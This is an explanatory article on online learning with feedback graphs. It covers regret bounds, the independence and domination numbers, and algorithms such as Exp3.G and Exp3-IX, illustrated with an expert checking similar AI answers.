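# Online learning with feedback graphs and the use of one expert review to judge similar outputs

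## Learning from partial feedback and the idea of a feedback graph

Online learning is a branch of machine learning theory that studies repeated decisions, where a learner can use the results of earlier choices to make better ones later. Often a choice also reveals something about the options the learner passed over. A feedback graph represents this as a network with one node for each option, where an edge from A to B means that choosing A also reveals how well B would have done. *From Bandits to Experts* (Mannor and Shamir, 2011) introduced the idea, with web advertising and sensor networks as its main examples. The idea also applies to a problem that users of AI models face, which is how to tell what an expert's check of one output reveals about similar outputs that nobody has checked.

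Suppose a housing charity asks an AI model five times how much notice a landlord must give. A solicitor checks one answer and finds it wrong. Two others give the same number of weeks in different words, a fourth partly overlaps with the checked answer, and the fifth is entirely different. If the resemblance is close enough, her check also gives a verdict on two or three of the other answers, but not on the fifth. Whether AI outputs resemble each other closely enough for this is a difficult empirical question. The theory assumes we already know which checks inform us about which answers, and we can then work out how much that information is worth.

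### The game and the regret

*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) describes a repeated game with K actions and T rounds. Before the first round, an adversary privately assigns each action a loss from 0 to 1 for every round. In each round, the learner, normally an algorithm, chooses one action, incurs its loss and observes some of that round's losses. The actions might be advertisements, stocks or answers from an AI model.

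"Adversary" is a technical term for whatever sets the losses, hostile or not. The theory makes no assumption about where the losses come from, so its guarantees hold even for losses chosen maliciously. The adversary here is oblivious, meaning that it cannot react to what the learner does.

The learner needs to randomise because an adversary can simulate a deterministic learner before the game begins and prepare a bad sequence for it (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*). With two actions, the adversary can give loss 1 to the action the learner will choose in each round and loss 0 to the other. After T rounds, the learner's total loss is T. The two actions' total losses add up to T, so one of them has a total of at most T/2, and the learner has done worse than that action by at least T/2. If the learner chooses randomly,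 the adversary can't know in advance which action to give the loss to.

A comparison of this kind, between the learner and a single action, is what the theory uses to score a learner. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. Here is a game with three actions and three rounds:

| Action | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
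| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

A learner that chooses B, then A, then C loses 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.3. The best single action, A, loses 1.2, so the regret is 1.1. Regret is measured against the best single action, even though someone who knew the whole table and could switch freely would lose only 0.4, by choosing A, C and A. A learner that happened to make those choices would have a negative regret of 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8.

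Since the learner randomises, the theory works with the average over its random choices. Write ℓₜ(i) for the loss of action i in round t, and Iₜ for the action that the learner chooses in that round. The expected regret is then

E[ℓ₁(I₁) + … + ℓ_T(I_T)] − minᵢ [ℓ₁(i) + … + ℓ_T(i)].

A learner that picks among A, B and C with equal probability in every round has an expected total loss of 1.5 and so an expected regret of 0.3. This regret depends on the learner and the table of losses, so the literature measures the difficulty of the game by the minimax regret, which is the expected regret of the best possible learner against the worst possible losses. If the minimax regret grows more slowly than T, the best learner learns in the sense that its regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

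### Seeing every loss and seeing only one

The minimax regret depends on what the learner sees. At one extreme, called full information or prediction with expert advice, the learner sees the losses of all K actions at the end of each round. Alon and colleagues give the example of an investor who puts all his money into one stock each day but can read the closing prices of all the others.

Bandit feedback is the other extreme, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. For example, a website that shows a visitor one advertisement can record whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. In the three-round game above, a learner that chose B, A and C would have seen only three of the nine losses: 0.6 for B, 0.9 for A and 0.8 for C. Those three losses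 make A look like the worst action, although it is the best.

Up to constant factors, the minimax regret is √(T ln K) under full information and √(KT) under bandit feedback. The full-information rate dates from the 1990s. The bandit rate took longer to establish because, for some years, the best known algorithms had a guarantee that was too large by a factor of √(ln K). Audibert and Bubeck (2010) removed that factor with a new algorithm in *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*. For the lower bound, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a proof that no learner can guarantee an expected regret below √(KT)/20.

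With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the regret bound is about 215 for a learner that sees every loss and 1,000 for one that sees a single loss per round. With 10,000 actions and the same number of rounds, the bounds are about 300 and 10,000. The last bound guarantees nothing, because losses of at most 1 cannot add up to a regret above 10,000. The number of actions therefore has little effect on the bound when the learner sees every loss, but a large effect when it sees only one per round. Seeing one loss per round is workable for someone with five AI answers to sort through, but not for someone with ten thousand.

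The usual intuition for the gap is that a bandit learner gets only 1/K of the information. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's sketch of the lower bound makes this more precise, and a numerical example illustrates it. Suppose 99 of 100 actions have a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the remaining action has loss 1 only 40% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, a bandit learner that spreads its choices evenly tries each action 100 times. The average of 100 fair tosses typically strays from one half by about 0.05, so two or three of the ordinary actions will look as good as the special one by luck. A learner that misses the special action incurs an extra loss of 0.1 per round, or 1,000 in total, which is exactly √(KT). Under full information, the learner sees all 100 losses in every round and can identify the special action after several hundred rounds. Adding actions still makes this slightly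 harder, because the luckiest of many ordinary actions looks better than the luckiest of a few, and this is where the ln K comes from.

### The feedback graph

Many real problems fall between these extremes. Mannor and Shamir give the example of a website with two advertisements for similar holiday packages in Hawaii. A visitor who clicks on the one displayed would probably have clicked on the other. But a click on an advertisement for running shoes doesn't suggest that the visitor would have clicked on one for wheelchair accessories. In their sensor network, each sensor covers an area that overlaps with its neighbours' areas, so a reading from one sensor also gives some information about the areas next to it.

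Their model keeps the repeated game and adds a graph on the actions. An edge from i to j means that choosing i gives the learner information about j. A self-loop, an edge from an action to itself, means that choosing the action reveals its own loss. Full information corresponds to the complete graph, in which every action has an edge to every action, including itself. Bandit feedback corresponds to the graph with only self-loops. The model is still in use. *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (2026) starts from the same two extremes.

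Mannor and Shamir's original paper uses rewards, while later work usually uses losses, but the two are equivalent (a reward of r is a loss of 1 − r). In their paper, an edge gives the learner an estimate of the neighbour's reward that is correct on average and stays within a fixed bound, but can be far off in any single round. *Nonstochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Graph-Structured Feedback* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2014) uses the simpler version that later became usual, in which an edge reveals the neighbour's exact loss. Both papers assume that every action has a self-loop, but later work drops this assumption.

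An edge from i to j means that the learner sees j's loss after choosing i. The two actions need not be alike, though the Hawaii example can give that impression, and j's loss may be 0.9 when i's is 0.1. In their conference slides, Mannor and Shamir contrast their model with earlier work that relied on affinity or statistical correlation between actions, and note that they assume neither.

The difference matters for the solicitor because she does not see the verdicts on the answers she leaves unchecked, but infers them from their likeness to those she checks. If an edge meant that two answers always have the same loss, the answers would fall into separate groups, with an edge between every two members of a group and none between groups. For example, if answer 1 had the same loss as answer 3, and answer 3 the same as answer 4, then answers 1 and 4 would also have the same loss. *Correlation-Aware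 Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026), which is about choosing a language model to handle each query, analyses a case where the graph splits this way and every choice reveals m further results. The K actions then form K/(m + 1) groups, so 12 actions with two extra observations each would form four groups of three.

Similarity measures seldom produce such tidy groups. Mannor and Shamir also consider actions at various distances from each other, with an edge between any two that are at most some fixed distance apart. For example, if five actions lie on a line at positions 0, 0.2, 0.8, 1.7 and 5, and the maximum distance for an edge is 1, then action 3 has edges to actions 1 and 4, but actions 1 and 4 have no edge between them.

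Edges may also run in only one direction, because one choice can reveal something about another without the second revealing anything about the first. *Bandits on Graphs and Structures* (Valko, 2016) gives the example of a shopper whose interest in video cameras suggests an interest in memory cards, though the reverse need not hold.

### Three numbers that describe a graph

The five actions on the line form a small example graph. Each action has a self-loop. Undirected edges, which carry information both ways, join actions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. Action 5 has no neighbours.

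| Choosing action | reveals the losses of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4 |
| 5 | 5 |

An independent set is a set of actions with no edge between any two of them, and the independence number α is the size of the largest such set. In this graph α is 3, and {1, 4, 5} is an example of a largest set. No independent set has four actions, because actions 1, 2 and 3 all have edges to each other and the set can contain only one of them. Choosing one action in {1, 4, 5} reveals nothing about the other two, so a learner confined to those three actions would be playing the bandit game. The definition ignores the direction of edges, so an edge either way keeps two actions out of the same independent set.

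The domination number, γ, is the smallest number of actions whose edges together reach every action. In the five-action graph it is 2, because action 3 reveals the losses of actions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and only action 5 reveals its own. The direction of an edge does matter here, since edges have to run from the chosen set to the rest. Finding the smallest such set is hard in a large graph, so Alon and colleagues use a greedy method, which keeps adding the action that reveals the most losses not yet covered. In this graph it takes action 3 and then action 5, which happens to be optimal.

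A clique is a group of actions in which every two have an edge between them. The clique-partition number is the smallest number of cliques into which all the actions can be divided. It is 3 for this graph, whose actions can be divided into {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5}, or into {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. Two cliques are too few, because action 5 needs its own and actions 1 and 4 cannot share the other. If the actions are the charity's five answers and the edges are sound, checking any one answer in a clique gives the result for every answer in it.

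All three numbers equal 1 in the complete graph and K in the graph with self-loops only, but they can differ in other graphs. An independent set can have at most one member in each clique, so the clique-partition number is never smaller than the independence number, though it can be larger. For example, five actions in a ring, each with an edge to its two neighbours, have an independence number of 2 and a clique-partition number of 3. Mannor and Shamir mention a much wider gap in random graphs, where each pair of actions has an edge with some fixed probability. In these graphs, the independence number grows like the logarithm of K, while the clique-partition number grows at least as fast as K/ln K.

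The domination number can be far below both the independence number and the clique-partition number. Suppose there are 100 actions, and one of them, the hub, has an edge to each of the other 99. The only other edges are self-loops. The domination number is 1, because choosing the hub reveals the loss of every action, but the other two numbers are both 99. To get this information, the learner has to choose the hub and incur its loss, and the hub may be the worst of the 100 actions.

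## How one observation updates the estimates of many actions

With a feedback graph, a learner usually sees some actions' losses much more often than others'. In the five-action graph, choosing any of four actions reveals the loss of action 3, but only choosing action 5 reveals the loss of action 5. A learner that added up the losses it saw would therefore favour the actions whose losses it seldom sees. Suppose it chooses uniformly at random, and that action 3 always has a loss of 0.3 and action 5 always has a loss of 0.9. It sees the loss of action 3 in 80% of rounds and that of action 5 in 20%, so their totals grow by an average of 0.24 and 0.18 per round, and action 5 wrongly looks better.

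Dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it corrects for this. This technique, called importance weighting, is the core of Exp3.G, which Alon and colleagues introduced in 2015. Exp3.G extends the standard bandit algorithm Exp3 to feedback graphs and is simplest when every action has a self-loop, as in the five-action graph.

### The steps of Exp3.G

The algorithm keeps a weight qₜ(i) for each action. The weights start out equal and always add up to 1. There are two settings: the learning rate η, which controls how strongly the weights react to a loss, and the exploration rate ξ, the share of rounds spent on choices made for information. Each round has five steps:

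1. Mix the weights with a uniform distribution, so that the probability of choosing action i is pₜ(i) = (1 − ξ)qₜ(i) + ξ/K.
2. Draw an action Iₜ with these probabilities and incur its loss.
3. Observe the loss of every action to which Iₜ has an edge, including its own.
4. For each action i, add up pₜ(j) over all the actions j that have an edge to i. The result, Pₜ(i), is the probability of seeing i's loss in this round. The estimate ℓ̂ₜ(i) is ℓₜ(i)/Pₜ(i) if the learner saw i's loss, and 0 if it did not.
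5. Multiply each weight by exp(−ηℓ̂ₜ(i)), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

In the complete graph, Pₜ(i) is always 1, so the estimates are the true losses. With ξ = 0, the algorithm is then Hedge, the classic algorithm for full information. In the graph with only self-loops, Pₜ(i) equals pₜ(i), and the update is the same as in Exp3.

### One round on the five-action graph

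In the first round, every action has probability 0.2. Action 1 has edges from actions 1, 2 and 3, so the learner sees its loss with probability 0.6. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the learner draws action 3, which reveals the losses of actions 1 to 4. The last column of the table shows the result of the same draw if the graph had only self-loops.

| Action | Probability of seeing its loss | Loss | Estimate | New weight | New weight with self-loops only |
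|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.196 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.206 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.206 | 0.170 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.208 |
| 5 | 0.2 | not seen | 0 | 0.216 | 0.208 |

With self-loops only, the learner can't distinguish between the four actions it didn't choose. With the graph, a single draw gives actions 1, 2 and 4 different weights. Actions 2 and 3 end up with the same weight despite their different losses, because the learner was less likely to see action 2. Action 5 gains weight although the learner found out nothing about it.

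If ξ is 0.1, the probability of choosing action 4 in the next round is 0.9 × 0.177 + 0.02, or about 0.179. The mixing in step 1 moves every probability slightly towards 0.2 and keeps each one at or above 0.02.

The estimate of 2.0 for action 4 is larger than any possible loss, and it makes no sense as a guess about this round, since the learner saw that the actual loss was 0.8. Such estimates are only useful when added up over many rounds, where a 2.0 in the rounds that reveal action 4 makes up for a 0 in the rounds that don't. Similarly, a solicitor who wants a verdict on one answer has no reason to divide by a probability, but the division is useful if she wants a total or an average over many answers and was more likely to see some than others.

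### Right on average, with less spread

Once the earlier rounds are over, the probabilities for the current round are fixed. The estimate ℓ̂ₜ(i) is then ℓₜ(i)/Pₜ(i) with probability Pₜ(i), and otherwise 0. Its mean is

Pₜ(i) × ℓₜ(i)/Pₜ(i) = ℓₜ(i),

so it is unbiased. For action 4, a 40% chance of 2.0 gives a mean of 0.8. If action 5 has a loss of 0.5, its estimate is 2.5 in a fifth of cases and 0 in the rest, which gives a mean of 0.5.

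This calculation assumes that the draw alone decides which losses the learner sees. *From Bandits to Experts: A Tale of Domination and Independence* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2013) notes that the construction fails if the feedback can also depend on the loss of the chosen action. Expert review could easily have this problem. For example, if the solicitor writes detailed notes only when she finds an error, and those notes are what make her check informative about other answers, the edges depend on the verdict.

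The average of the squared estimate, its second moment, measures how widely the estimate swings:

Pₜ(i) × (ℓₜ(i)/Pₜ(i))² = ℓₜ(i)²/Pₜ(i) ≤ 1/Pₜ(i),

where the last step holds because losses are at most 1. For the five actions under uniform play, the limits are about 1.67, 1.67, 1.25, 2.5 and 5. With self-loops only, all five limits would be 5. The estimates are unbiased in both cases, so what the extra edges contribute is a reduction in the spread.

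### From the estimates to a regret bound

The link between spread and regret comes from a standard inequality for exponential weights. The derivation is simplest without exploration, so that pₜ and qₜ are the same. Each action starts with a weight of 1, the rescaling in step 5 is omitted, and Wₜ is the total weight at the start of round t. In the worked round, the total falls from 5 to 4.626, or 0.9252 of its previous value.

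How far the total falls depends on the learner's estimated loss. For any x of at least 0, e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, and therefore

Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ ≤ 1 − η Σᵢ pₜ(i)ℓ̂ₜ(i) + (η²/2) Σᵢ pₜ(i)ℓ̂ₜ(i)².

In the worked round, the first sum is 0.8 and the second is 1.1, so the right-hand side is 1 − 0.08 + 0.0055 = 0.9255, just above the true ratio. Now take logarithms, use ln(1 + x) ≤ x, and add up all the rounds. Write A for the total of the first sum over the game, which is the learner's estimated loss, and B for the total of the second. Then

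ln(W_{T+1}/K) ≤ −ηA + (η²/2)B.

The total weight is also at least as large as the weight of any single action k. If L̂(k) is the sum of k's estimates, that weight is exp(−ηL̂(k)), so

ln(W_{T+1}/K) ≥ −ηL̂(k) − ln K.

Putting the two together and dividing by η gives

A − L̂(k) ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2)B.

So far this is a statement about estimates. Because they are unbiased, A has the same expectation as the learner's real loss, and L̂(k) has the same expectation as the real loss of action k. The limit on the second moment takes care of B. One draw produces several estimates at once, so they are correlated, but this has no effect on the expectation of a sum. The result, as Alon and colleagues (2013) prove, is

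expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σₜ E[Qₜ], where Qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ(i)/Pₜ(i).

A small learning rate makes the first term large because the learner is slow to abandon bad actions. A large learning rate makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to estimates that vary widely. The graph affects the bound only through Qₜ.

Each ratio pₜ(i)/Pₜ(i) is the probability that the learner chose action i, given that it saw i's loss. In the worked round, the ratios are 1/3, 1/3, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 2.42. With self-loops only, the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose, so every ratio is 1 and the sum is 5. In the complete graph, the sum is always 1.

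### Why the independence number appears

Q changes from round to round with the learner's probabilities, so a guarantee for the whole game requires an upper bound on Q that holds for any probabilities. If the graph is undirected and every action has a self-loop, the independence number α is such a bound.

The proof by Alon and colleagues (2013) repeatedly removes the action i with the smallest P, together with its neighbours, until no actions are left. Every action r in the first group removed has P(r) ≥ P(i), so the group's ratios p(r)/P(r) add up to at most the group's total p(r) divided by P(i). That total is P(i) by definition, so the group contributes at most 1 to Q. Recalculating P after each removal can only make it smaller and the remaining ratios larger, so each later group also contributes at most 1 to the original Q. Each removal takes out all the neighbours of the selected action,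 so no two selected actions are neighbours. They therefore form an independent set, which has at most α actions, so Q is at most α.

In the five-action graph with uniform play, action 5 has the smallest P, and removing it subtracts 1 from Q. Action 4 comes next, and removing it along with action 3 subtracts 0.5 + 0.25. Actions 1 and 2 account for the remaining 0.67, so Q is 2.42, below the limit of 3. The selected actions, 5, 4 and 1, form one of the graph's largest independent sets.

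Mannor and Shamir had already proved the same fact by a different method. If two neighbouring actions both have positive probability, moving their combined probability to the right one of the two never lowers Q. Repeating this leaves all the probability on an independent set, where every ratio is 1 and Q equals the number of actions in the set. Their proof also shows when Q reaches the limit. For example, a learner that splits its choices equally between actions 1, 4 and 5 has a Q of exactly 3.

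With Q at most α in every round, the expected regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηαT/2. The best learning rate makes the two terms equal. This is η = √(2 ln K/(αT)), and the bound becomes

expected regret ≤ √(2αT ln K).

For the five-action graph over 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 311, compared with 401 with self-loops only. The learning rate would be about 0.01, whereas the rate of 0.1 in the worked example would suit a game of roughly 107 rounds.

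This tuning requires α, which is hard to compute in a large graph. A rough value is enough, since an error of a factor of two in either direction raises the bound by only about 6%. Mannor and Shamir suggest running several copies of the algorithm, each with a guess at α twice as large as the last, and using a bandit algorithm to choose among them. This adds a logarithmic factor to the bound.

### When edges run in one direction

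The proof fails for directed graphs. Each step now removes the selected action and every action with an edge into it. An action that only receives an edge from the selected one stays in the graph, and a later step may select it, in which case the selected actions are not an independent set. The edges among the selected actions still cannot form a cycle, so Q is at most the size of the largest set of actions with no cycle among them, which can be much larger than α.

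Alon and colleagues (2013) give the example of choosing a route, where driving a long route reveals the travel time of every shorter route within it, but driving a shorter route doesn't reveal the time of a longer one. Suppose there are 100 routes from the same city, each extending the previous one by one stretch, so that choosing a route reveals its own loss and the losses of all shorter routes. Every two routes have an edge between them, so α is 1. The graph has no cycles, so the weaker limit is 100.

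Q can be large here. If the learner chooses the shortest route half the time, the next one a quarter of the time, and so on, the ratio of the probability of choosing a route to the probability of seeing it is 1/2 for every route except the last, where it is 1. These ratios add up to a Q of 50.5. With uniform play on the same graph, Q is only about 5.2. To reach 50.5, the learner has to choose the longest route with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and no algorithm needs to allow a probability that small.

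Exploration prevents this by putting a floor under the probabilities. Alon and colleagues prove that if every action has a probability of at least ε, then

Q ≤ 4α ln(4K/(αε)).

Uniform exploration guarantees ε = ξ/K. With 10,000 routes in a similar chain and a 1% exploration rate, the limit on Q is about 98, whereas the halving pattern would give about 5,000. The limit doesn't help in small graphs, because Q can never exceed K anyway.

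The logarithm comes from counting incoming edges. If all K actions are equally likely, each ratio is 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of other actions with an edge into that action. Turán's theorem implies that a graph with a small independence number must have many edges, so some action has d at least K/(2α) − 1/2. Its ratio is at most 2α/(α + K). The proof removes this action and applies the same argument to the remaining K − 1 actions, then K − 2, and so on. These upper bounds sum to at most 2α ln(1 + K/α). For unequal probabilities, the proof replaces each action with a number of identical copies proportional to its probability, all with edges to each other. This doesn't change α, but a lower floor requires more copies, so ε appears inside the logarithm.

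Exploration has its own cost. It adds at most ξT to the regret, since a round spent exploring costs at most 1. If ξ is no more than one half, the weights are at most twice the probabilities, and the bound becomes

expected regret ≤ ξT + (ln K)/η + η Σₜ E[Qₜ].

When ξ and η are both around 1/√(αT), the regret of Exp3.G is of order √(αT) × ln(KT). This is the same as for undirected graphs, apart from logarithmic factors.

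### Other ways to explore

Several algorithms before Exp3.G used the same kind of estimate. They differ in how they explore and in whether they need the graph before choosing an action or only afterwards. The last column gives the number that replaces K in their regret bounds for directed graphs, ignoring logarithms.

| Algorithm | Exploration | Needs the graph | Directed graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
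| ELP (2011) | forced, set by a linear program | before choosing | clique-partition number |
| Exp3-SET (2013) | none | after choosing | largest set without a cycle |
| Exp3-DOM (2013) | forced, on a dominating set | before choosing | independence number |
| Exp3-IX (2014) | implicit | after choosing | independence number |
| Exp3.G (2015) | forced, uniform | after choosing | independence number |

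Mannor and Shamir began with a simpler method, ExpBan. It divides the graph into cliques, runs a full-information algorithm inside each clique, and uses a bandit algorithm to choose among the cliques. Its regret depends on the number of cliques, and finding a good division is computationally hard.

ELP, their main algorithm, avoids the division. It chooses its exploration probabilities by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, to make the smallest probability of seeing any action as large as possible. In the five-action graph, it splits exploration equally between actions 3 and 5. Every action then has a 50% chance of being seen during exploration, whereas under uniform exploration action 5 has only a 20% chance.

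Mannor and Shamir also compared ExpBan and ELP with plain Exp3 on random graphs of 300 actions over 30,000 rounds. One action gave a reward three quarters of the time and the others half the time. When each pair of actions had a 5% chance of an edge, all three algorithms did about equally well. With more edges, both graph algorithms outperformed Exp3, and at intermediate densities ELP was clearly better than ExpBan. The experiment supports the claim that ELP's advantage holds in practice as well as in the analysis, but the graphs were artificial and the algorithms were given every edge.

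Exp3-SET is Exp3.G without exploration, and its bound for undirected graphs is the √(2αT ln K) derived above. This is slightly better than ELP's √(3αT ln K), and Exp3-SET doesn't need a linear program or advance knowledge of the graph. It also does well on directed graphs whose edges are redrawn at random in every round. With 100 actions and a 10% chance of each edge, the bound is about the same as for a bandit problem with 10 actions. For arbitrary directed graphs, however, Q can still grow as it does in the chain of routes.

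The analysis of Exp3-DOM showed that the independence number is the right measure for directed graphs, up to logarithmic factors, contrary to a conjecture by Mannor and Shamir. The algorithm uses a greedy method to find a small set of actions that together reveal all the others, and it explores only those. Since the size of this set can change from round to round, Exp3-DOM runs about log₂ K copies of Exp3, one for each range of sizes. Alon and colleagues later found that when every action has a self-loop, uniform exploration is enough and these steps are unnecessary.

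### Implicit exploration

Forced exploration means sometimes choosing an action that the learner already has good reason to think is bad. Kocák, Neu, Valko and Munos proposed an alternative in 2014, which Valko describes in his thesis as "merely pretending to explore". Their algorithm, Exp3-IX, draws actions from the exponential weights alone and adds a small constant c to the denominator of the estimate:

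ℓ̂ₜ(i) = ℓₜ(i)/(Pₜ(i) + c) if the learner saw i's loss, and 0 otherwise.

With c = 0.05, the estimate for action 4 in the worked round is 0.8/0.45, or about 1.78, instead of 2.0. The constant hardly matters for actions the learner often sees, but it makes a large difference for those it rarely sees. If an action has a loss of 1 and a 0.1% chance of being visible, the ordinary estimate when the learner sees it is 1,000, while the new one is about 20.

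The estimate is no longer unbiased. Its mean is ℓₜ(i) × Pₜ(i)/(Pₜ(i) + c), which is always slightly too low. For action 4, it is 0.71 instead of 0.8. This bias affects the regret bound in two ways. Underestimating the best action's loss makes the comparison with that action stricter, and the upper bound still holds. Underestimating the learner's own loss does weaken the bound, but only by c Σᵢ pₜ(i)/(Pₜ(i) + c) per round at most. The second moment is now at most 1/(Pₜ(i) + c), so the same sum appears in both places:

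expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2 + c) Σₜ E[Σᵢ pₜ(i)/(Pₜ(i) + c)].

The constant c in the denominator serves the same purpose as the floor on the probabilities. In the chain of 100 routes with the halving pattern, c = 0.01 reduces the sum from 50.5 to about 3.6. For any directed graph with self-loops, the sum is at most of order α times a logarithm. If c is about as large as η, the regret is of order √(αT ln K ln(KT)), which is lower than the bound for Exp3-DOM by a factor of √(ln K). Exp3-IX also adjusts its learning rate as it runs, so it needs neither α nor the number of rounds in advance.

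All of these bounds limit the regret averaged over the learner's random draws, so a single unlucky run can be worse. In 2014, Alon and colleagues presented ELP.P, a variant of ELP whose bound holds for a single run with any chosen probability below 1. For directed graphs, this bound depends on the size of the largest set of actions with no cycle among them. Valko reports that Neu proved a bound of this type for Exp3-IX in 2015 that depends on the independence number instead.

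*Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* keeps the Exp3 update but lowers the probability of choosing actions whose losses the learner is unlikely to see. This gives a tighter regret bound when the best action has a small total loss.

Every algorithm in the table requires the learner to know more about the graph than which losses it saw. To divide action 4's loss by 0.4, the learner has to know that action 4 would also have revealed it, and that actions 1, 2 and 5 would not. If it wrongly believed that action 2 also had an edge to action 4, it would divide by 0.6, and the estimate would average 0.53 instead of 0.8. Valko points out that a learner can normally tell where its observations came from, but may not know which other choices would have led to them. Similarly, the solicitor needs to know which answers her check covers and, for each of those answers, which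 other checks would have covered it.

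## How far related observations can lower regret

On an undirected graph with all its self-loops, the regret of Exp3-SET is at most √(2αT ln K), where α is the graph's independence number. In a long game, no algorithm can improve on √(αT) by more than a constant factor, so the independence number limits how much related observations can lower regret.

The limit applies to strongly observable graphs. An action is strongly observable if the learner sees its loss whenever it chooses that action, or whenever it chooses any other action. A graph is strongly observable if all its actions are, so every graph in which each action has a self-loop qualifies. Weakly observable graphs, in which some actions are observable but not strongly observable, have a higher minimax regret.

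### Hiding the best action in an independent set

Mannor and Shamir proved the lower bound by showing that the problem can be as hard as a bandit problem with α actions. In outline, the adversary selects a largest independent set and gives every action outside it a loss of 1 in every round. Each action inside the set has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, except one, whose probability of a loss of 1 is lower by a small gap Δ. A learner that stays inside the set faces the bandit problem.

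Suppose α is 20 and T is 100,000. The adversary sets Δ to √(α/T), or about 0.014. Detecting a gap of Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² observations, or 5,000 per action. Observing all 20 actions that often would take 100,000 rounds, the entire game. Meanwhile, the learner mostly chooses ordinary actions and loses about 0.014 per round, for a total of about 1,414, or √(αT).

The learner could also choose an action outside the set, which may reveal all 20 members at once. Choosing that action 5,000 times would be enough to find the best member, but each choice incurs about half a unit more loss than a choice inside the set, which adds about 2,500 to the regret. Up to constant factors, the regret is T/α if the learner leaves the set and √(αT) if it stays, so leaving doesn't lower regret once T is at least α³.

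Mannor and Shamir proved that every learner has regret of at least 0.06√(αT) on some sequence of losses if the number of rounds T is at least 374α³, where α is the size of the graph's largest independent set. For α = 20, this requires about 3 million rounds. If no action has more than d neighbours, a number of rounds of order d²α is enough, because the learner then needs many different actions outside the independent set to observe all of it.

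The theorem also covers strongly observable graphs that are missing self-loops. Alon and colleagues point out that adding the missing self-loops leaves α unchanged and can only help the learner, who can ignore the extra feedback. So if regret in the game with the added self-loops is of order √(αT), regret in the original game is at least of that order.

### The size of the gain

With 1,000 actions and 100,000 rounds, √(KT) is 10,000, while √(αT) with α = 20 is about 1,414. Regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.014. A bandit learner would need 5 million rounds to reach 0.014, which is K/α = 50 times the 100,000 rounds needed with the graph. These figures ignore constants and logarithms. With them included, the bound for Exp3-SET is about 5,257, compared with about 37,170 if the graph had only self-loops.

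By Turán's theorem, actions in an undirected graph with these values of K and α have an average of at least K/α − 1 = 49 neighbours. If the actions were 1,000 prompts for an AI model, trying one prompt would have to reveal, on average, how well at least 49 others would have done.

The edges also need to be spread across the graph. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 actions all reveal each other and the other 500 reveal only themselves. Actions then have about 250 neighbours on average, but α is 501 and √(αT) is still about 7,080.

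### Short games

The condition that T is at least α³ fails for many large graphs. With α = 1,000, it requires a billion rounds. Kocák and Carpentier (2023), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs: The True Shape of Regret*, found that √(αT) can greatly overestimate the regret in shorter games.

Their main example is a hub action that reveals the losses of all the other actions, each of which reveals only its own. In a game with fewer than α³ rounds, the minimax regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and the learner should choose the hub often even if it is clearly a bad action. Mannor and Shamir had used the same example to argue that such a "super-action" is practically useless, because α is still K − 1, but this is true only in a long game.

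With 1,000 other actions and 100,000 rounds, √(αT) is 10,000, while T^(2/3) is about 2,154. If the losses come from fixed distributions, the learner can achieve the lower rate by choosing the hub T^(2/3) times and then committing to the action with the lowest average loss. Exploration adds at most 2,154 to the regret. The averages are then accurate to within roughly 0.02, so the remaining rounds add about the same amount.

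For other graphs, the rate depends on which actions are still in contention. Kocák and Carpentier let the adversary select a set I of near-optimal actions. The learner then divides I into two parts. It explores the first part, J, by choosing actions in I, which costs little per round, and the second part by choosing actions from anywhere in the graph, which may cost up to 1 per round. If a is the smallest number of actions in I that together reveal J, and b is the smallest number of actions in the whole graph that together reveal the rest of I, the regret is of order

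max{√(aT), b^(1/3) T^(2/3)}.

The learner chooses the division that minimizes this quantity, and the adversary chooses the set I that maximizes the result. The final value, called the problem complexity, equals the minimax regret up to logarithmic factors for every graph with self-loops and every horizon T. When T is at least α³, the problem complexity is exactly √(αT).

For example, suppose a hub reveals 900 actions and another 100 actions reveal only themselves. Over 100,000 rounds, the learner can use the hub for the 900 and ordinary bandit exploration for the 100. Regret is then of order T^(2/3) + √(100T), or about 5,300, compared with 10,000 for √(αT). Neither the independence number nor the domination number of the whole graph gives this figure.

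Kocák and Carpentier also present an algorithm, Exp3-EX, that achieves the minimax rate by adding exploration of informative actions. Its regret bound establishes how regret grows with the graph and the horizon, but it includes a factor of 240,000 and several powers of ln K, so for now it is too large to be useful in practical games.

### The logarithm between the two extremes

The upper and lower bounds for long games still differ by a factor of about √(ln K). The lower bound is too low for full information, where α = 1. With 1,000 actions and 100,000 rounds, √(αT) is 316, but the minimax rate √(T ln K) is 831. Under bandit feedback, where α = K, the upper bound is too high because the correct rate, √(KT), has no logarithm.

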